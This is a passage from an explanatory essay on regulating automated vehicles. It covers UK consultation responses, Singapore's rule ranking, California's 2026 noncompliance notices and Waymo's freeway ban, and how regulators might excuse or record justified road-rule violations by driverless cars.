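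Mobileye wanted government, industry and consumers to decide together how to trade safety against usefulness, since the safest vehicle, it wrote, "never leaves the garage". Uber suggested public meetings and formal comment, partly so that people would not see a changed rule as a cut in safety. Parkin, the transport engineer who opposed edging through crowds, thought manufacturers should show that their cars comply with the existing rules, and that the state should not pay for a digital version of those rules. Another respondent, Jacob Hardy, said that collaborating with developers to change the rules raised "instant questions about regulatory capture", where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

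That worry is reasonable. Developers have the data, know how their planners work and can afford to send people to every meeting, while a walking charity may struggle to send anyone. All the voting members of the IEEE group that lists assumptions for safety models are companies. But if regulators stay away, developers choose the parameters alone. It seems better to include regulators, publish what each side asked for, and leave the final decision to somebody who answers to voters.

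The manufacturers' trade body, the SMMT, objected for a different reason, fearing that a code would take a long time to write and would help latecomers more than firms that had already spent huge sums teaching machines to interpret road rules. Those firms would lose an advantage, but the public would probably gain if every car interpreted a stop sign as well as the best one does.

FiveAI, which had asked for the code, wanted it to specify what a car must achieve and let developers work out how. For example, the code might set a maximum risk of harming a pedestrian without prescribing how to calculate that risk. Developers could then use methods invented later, and regulators would not have to review software line by line.

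The separation is hard to maintain because the result depends on the calculation. Suppose the code allows a car to pass a stopped van if the risk of seriously injuring a pedestrian is below 1 in 500,000. One developer estimates the risk of a particular pass at 1 in 200,000, so its car waits. Another assumes that people step out less often, estimates 1 in a million for the same pass, and its car goes. Both have followed the code, so the regulator would have to check their estimates against what happens on the road. If the second developer's cars made a million such passes and seriously injured five people instead of the predicted one, its estimate was almost certainly too low. Near-misses would give a warning before that many people were hurt.

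Some of the code is much easier to write. Two British parking and traffic-penalty bodies pointed out in a joint response that digital maps can already include the legal orders that set local traffic restrictions. A car can therefore look up where a restriction applies, even if nobody has specified when the car may break it. Transport Systems Catapult thought a machine-readable Highway Code would be useful as one layer of a car's decision-making, roughly as human drivers use the printed one.

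The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded in 2019 that regulators could not write a code with a precise rule for every instance, because they could not predict every scenario. The commissions thought it equally unrealistic to ask developers to prescribe their cars' behaviour for every scenario in advance. Mobileye still disagreed when the commissions consulted again. According to *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses, the company believed that the state should eventually set precise rules and that its own safety model, RSS, could be their basis. It also argued that courts can excuse a human driver's departure from the rules afterwards, whereas for automated vehicles there is "no option other than defining these scenarios ex-ante".

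Mobileye is largely right about exceptions, since the software has to do something when the car reaches the van. But Mobileye is too confident about RSS, which has no term for a painted line and leaves others to choose its parameters.

### One code or two

The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, which does vehicle research for insurers, wanted the same road rules for human drivers and automated vehicles. They warned that a separate Highway Code for automated vehicles could confuse road users. A pedestrian at a crossing should not have to work out whether a human is driving an approaching car to know whether it must stop. Transport for London and Goodwin also wanted one set of rules.

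The law firm Mills & Reeve thought making automated vehicles emulate human driving was like designing the first automobiles to act like horses. Another respondent, Andrew Catlin, imagined cars crossing each other's paths at junctions without stopping, because each would receive data on the others' planned movements. This might be efficient on a road used only by connected vehicles, but nobody could safely walk across the junction.

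A single code could still include extra numbers for machines. The Highway Code tells drivers to give vulnerable road users space when overtaking, and Driverless Futures, a university research project, pointed out that an ADS needs that space specified as a distance. A human driver could use the same distance as a guide. But few people could use the 304 metres of clear road calculated earlier for passing the van, because they can't judge that distance by eye. The human driver and the ADS would have the same duty to pass only when it is safe, and the ADS would also be given the distance.

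The arrangement becomes unfair if the figure lets an ADS do something that people may not. Suppose a regulator lets driverless taxis cross a solid line after waiting a minute, in a country where the law has no exception for stopped vehicles. A human driver fined for the same manoeuvre would have good reason to complain. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, made a similar point to the commissions. It said that people already accept a "hierarchy of rules", and that any debate about when drivers may depart from the strict rules should cover human drivers too.

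### Singapore's ranking and the British forum

In January 2019, Singapore published the first part of Technical Reference 68, which covers how automated vehicles should behave. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, it ranks road rules by importance, with safety as the primary objective and traffic flow as the secondary one. It also calls for tests of acceptable driving to shift from "ambiguous, subjective and qualitative references" to measurements. One of its examples, crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car, is close to the blocked-lane case.

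With a public ranking, a developer at least knows that keeping traffic moving can matter. But somebody still has to decide which risks are too small to count, as with any ranking that puts safety first.

The commissions were more interested in how Singapore reached its decisions, which was through a working group of developers and regulators chaired by a respected independent expert. They proposed a similar British forum to discuss how existing road rules apply to automated vehicles, encourage developers to interpret the rules consistently, and help the public understand when a car might cross a white line or mount the pavement.

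In the later consultation, 72 of 76 respondents supported the forum and none opposed it. Agreement was easier because the proposal left every difficult question to the forum. According to a 2021 summary by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, respondents wanted the forum to consider questions such as when a car may depart from a road rule and what values to use for reasonable worst-case assumptions about other road users. Driverless Futures suggested that the forum commission social research and copy the public engagement of the authority that regulates fertility treatment in Britain.

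Under the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's final recommendations of January 2022, the forum would include developers, regulators, road user groups and other experts. It could make recommendations to national or local government but could not change road rules. This limits the damage that a captured forum could do, but a developer could wait years for the law to change after the forum reached a sensible agreement about, for example, stopped vans. The government's draft safety principles of June 2026 left open whether a minister may authorise a car that breaks rules by design, which is the sort of question that respondents wanted the forum to discuss.

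### The developer's safety case

With no official figure, the developer has to choose its own and defend it. The commissions recommended that a firm seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle submit a safety case, a documented argument that a particular system is safe in a particular context. The regulator sets the level of safety and may order more tests, but the firm chooses most of the evidence. A senior person signs the safety case and could face criminal sanctions for failing to take proper care that the information is correct and complete.

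A safety case gives the developer a strong reason to be honest about its parameters, but it doesn't give the public a say in them. A firm could truthfully tell a regulator that its cars wait 44 seconds before crossing a solid line, and the regulator could accept this, without anyone who lives along the road hearing about it.

The commissions had asked in 2018 whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they place on human lives. Of the 115 who answered, 71 said yes, 11 said no and 33 gave another answer. Supporters mostly thought that openness would increase trust. Many respondents, including some supporters, wanted the government to set the policies. Transport Systems Catapult feared that manufacturers would otherwise use their policies for marketing and compete to protect their own passengers by putting other people at greater risk. A car dealers'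 association was happy to leave the matter to competition. But a cyclist who bears the risk of a close pass did not choose the car, so she has very little influence through the market over how it drives.

The SMMT objected that published policies would be too abstract to be very informative. It is probably right about policies written as statements of values, since every manufacturer will claim to put safety first. In a personal response, Richard Morris of Innovate UK, a government innovation agency, more usefully suggested that developers describe how they expect their cars to behave in a range of ethically difficult scenarios, in enough detail for an accident investigator to compare the description with what a car did.

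The National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards, warned that companies might describe their policies too differently to compare. A regulator could avoid this by giving every developer the same scenarios. One might be a van stopped beside a solid line, with nobody in its driving seat and a clear view of 200 metres. Each developer would state how long its car would wait, how fast it would pass and what would stop it from passing. Developers could answer without revealing their software, and residents could understand the answers.

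### From a U-turn to a permit restriction

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it, but there was no driver to ticket. Popular Science reports that the police department later explained that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", and that the officers had told a Waymo representative about the "glitch" through the car's speakers.

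Californian citations for moving violations had to go to a licensed driver, which made it difficult to cite a driverless car. Parking tickets had never caused this difficulty, because they go to a vehicle's registered owner. Waymo received 589 of them in San Francisco in 2024, at an average of about $110 each.

California passed a law in 2024 to close this gap, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules that took effect on 1 July 2026. If a car made the same U-turn now, the procedure would be:

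1. The officer may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, and may tell the car's remote operator that it is coming.
2. The manufacturer reports the details to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in more serious cases.
3. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates if necessary.
4. The DMV decides whether the manufacturer has to correct anything.
5. If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

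The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the officer's part, and Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) gives the time limits. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, a DMV spokesman describes the later steps and says the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

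A restriction can limit the size of a fleet, where it drives, how fast and in what weather. Most of these limits also define a car's operational design domain (ODD), so the DMV can in effect change the ODD after seeing how the car behaves.

A notice carries no fine. Koopman, quoted by Speedway Media, argues that a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large technology company anyway, while a record of violations lets the DMV act on a pattern. Matthew Raifman, a transport researcher at Berkeley, compared the system in Popular Science to the permits that limit pollution from power plants, under which a regulator responds to violations by negotiating changes and can eventually shut the plant. State Senator Dave Cortese thinks the rules may not change how companies operate much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

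The system's main advantage is that one notice can lead to a software update that stops thousands of cars from repeating a mistake, such as an illegal U-turn, whereas a ticket may correct only the driver who receives it. An update can also fail in thousands of cars, as Waymo's continuing trouble with school buses showed.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they posed an "imminent hazard". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101. Another, on Highway 280, had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was holding back traffic. Press coverage up to mid-November 2026 does not seem to include a count of the notices that police have issued, or their outcomes.

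The ban began on 11 November, after Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company stopped using freeways in May after similar incidents at construction sites, recalled its cars and returned to them in July. After the DMV's order, it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

Neither account mentions a notice of noncompliance, so the ban is not evidence that the notices work. The ban suggests that the DMV will act on a pattern of violations even when nobody has been hurt in the construction zones. It also resembles FiveAI's separation of what from how, because Waymo can choose its own remedy but must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV must judge how much evidence is enough, and the failure of the previous remedy is a good reason to ask for more.

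### Warnings and fines in Britain

The commissions designed a similar system for Britain in the work that led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In their example, a speed camera records a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. The police write to the registered keeper, who replies that the car was driving itself. If the software seems to be at fault, the police pass the case to a regulator, which finds out from the developer how and why it happened and chooses a sanction.

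| | California since July 2026 | The British system as the commissions proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual source of a case | A police notice to the manufacturer | Police, local authorities or insurers |
| Money penalty for a moving violation | None | Possible, at the regulator's discretion |
| Milder responses | Review and correction | Warnings and compliance orders |
| Severest response | Loss of the operating permit | Loss of authorisation to self-drive |

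Of the 68 people and organisations that answered a question about the British sanctions, 58 agreed with the whole range, which also included orders to provide redress and meetings with the people affected. The SMMT wanted a legal maximum for fines, in case large ones discouraged innovation. Insurers wanted fines large enough that a developer could not pay them and carry on as before. Both concerns are easier to meet when the regulator can also order a correction, because it then does not have to rely on fines alone.

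Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, doubted that a regulator would have the expertise to specify the correction. It suggested giving the developer a deadline to show that it had taken appropriate steps. The Californian order works much like this but has no deadline.

The British proposal also covers minor violations. FirstGroup, a bus operator, pointed out that a car straying into a bus lane may delay up to 100 people without endangering any of them. A regulator that looked only at safety would miss this, along with most of the problems caused by a car waiting too long behind a van.

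The regulator would establish why a car broke a rule before penalising the developer, who could challenge both the finding and the sanction. The commissions wrote that a developer would not, for example, automatically receive the £130 fine that a human driver gets for stopping in a box junction. Neither system has a published procedure for deciding that a car was right to break a rule.

### Excusing a justified violation

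Suppose a police officer sees a driverless taxi cross a solid line to pass a stopped van, in a place where the law makes no exception for this. The officer could ignore it, as he might for a human driver. He seems to have that choice in California, where an officer "may" issue a notice.

If a person were driving, the officer could ask her why she crossed the line, and his decision would apply only to that crossing. With a driverless taxi, he can see that the lane was blocked, but he can't tell whether the software recognised a parked van or the car merely drifted over the line. If he takes no action, the DMV may never hear about a manoeuvre that thousands of other cars could repeat that day.

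It would therefore make sense for the officer to report the crossing and the regulator to decide whether to excuse it. A notice would then be closer to a request for an explanation than to a conviction. The regulator would have to mark excused violations in its records, or a company whose cars made sensible exceptions would look worse than one whose cars blocked the road.

Morris proposed separating two cases. If a car did what its developer had described and the result was unacceptable, the developer should change its policy. If the car did something else, an investigator should look for a fault. Adding justified violations gives four possibilities.

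| | The regulator accepts the manoeuvre | The regulator does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The car did what the developer had described | Excuse it, and decide whether the policy can stand | Make the developer change the policy |
| The car did something else | Look for a fault, since the good result may have been luck | Make the developer repair the fault |

The evidence would have to cover the period before the car crossed the line. The regulator would need to know how long the car had waited, how much of the oncoming lane its sensors could detect, the software's confidence level that the van was parked, and whether a remote assistant approved the manoeuvre. The company would supply much of this and has an interest in the outcome, so the officer's own account and any camera footage would be a useful check. The minimum that the commissions recommended recording, which was location data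 for collisions and for when the ADS switched on or off, would not be enough because a justified crossing normally involves no collision. The commissions also wanted developers to give regulators other data on request, but developers can supply only what the car has kept.

The regulator then has to decide how widely the excuse applies. If 3,000 cars each pass one van a day in this way, excusing the manoeuvre allows more than a million crossings a year. Other developers will reasonably expect the same treatment. So even if the regulator finds one crossing harmless, it still has to consider whether it would accept the crossing every time the software assessed a scene the same way, including at dusk or outside a school.

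If the regulator allows an exception to a road rule, it should publish the exception with its conditions, such as a minimum wait, a maximum speed and a required length of clear road. Otherwise the exception would be a private permission for one company. A body like the proposed forum could then recommend changing the road rule, which would extend the exception to human drivers.

Regulators should not turn every violation they excuse into a rule. If a car swerves onto an empty pavement to avoid a child, the regulator may well excuse the swerve but still require the car to approach that kind of street more slowly. Publishing a rule that permits the swerve could give the developer less reason to prevent such emergencies.

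This depends on the regulator learning about violations, and police officers see very few of them. The law firm Burges Salmon suggested that British developers should have to report their own legal breaches. Self-reporting is more practical for an ADS than for human drivers, since some planners already record which rule they relaxed and by how much. A developer could send the regulator a monthly list of every time its cars deliberately crossed a solid line. A car that runs on a single neural network would need a separate monitor to produce that list, because the network may plan a path over the line without classifying it as a breach.
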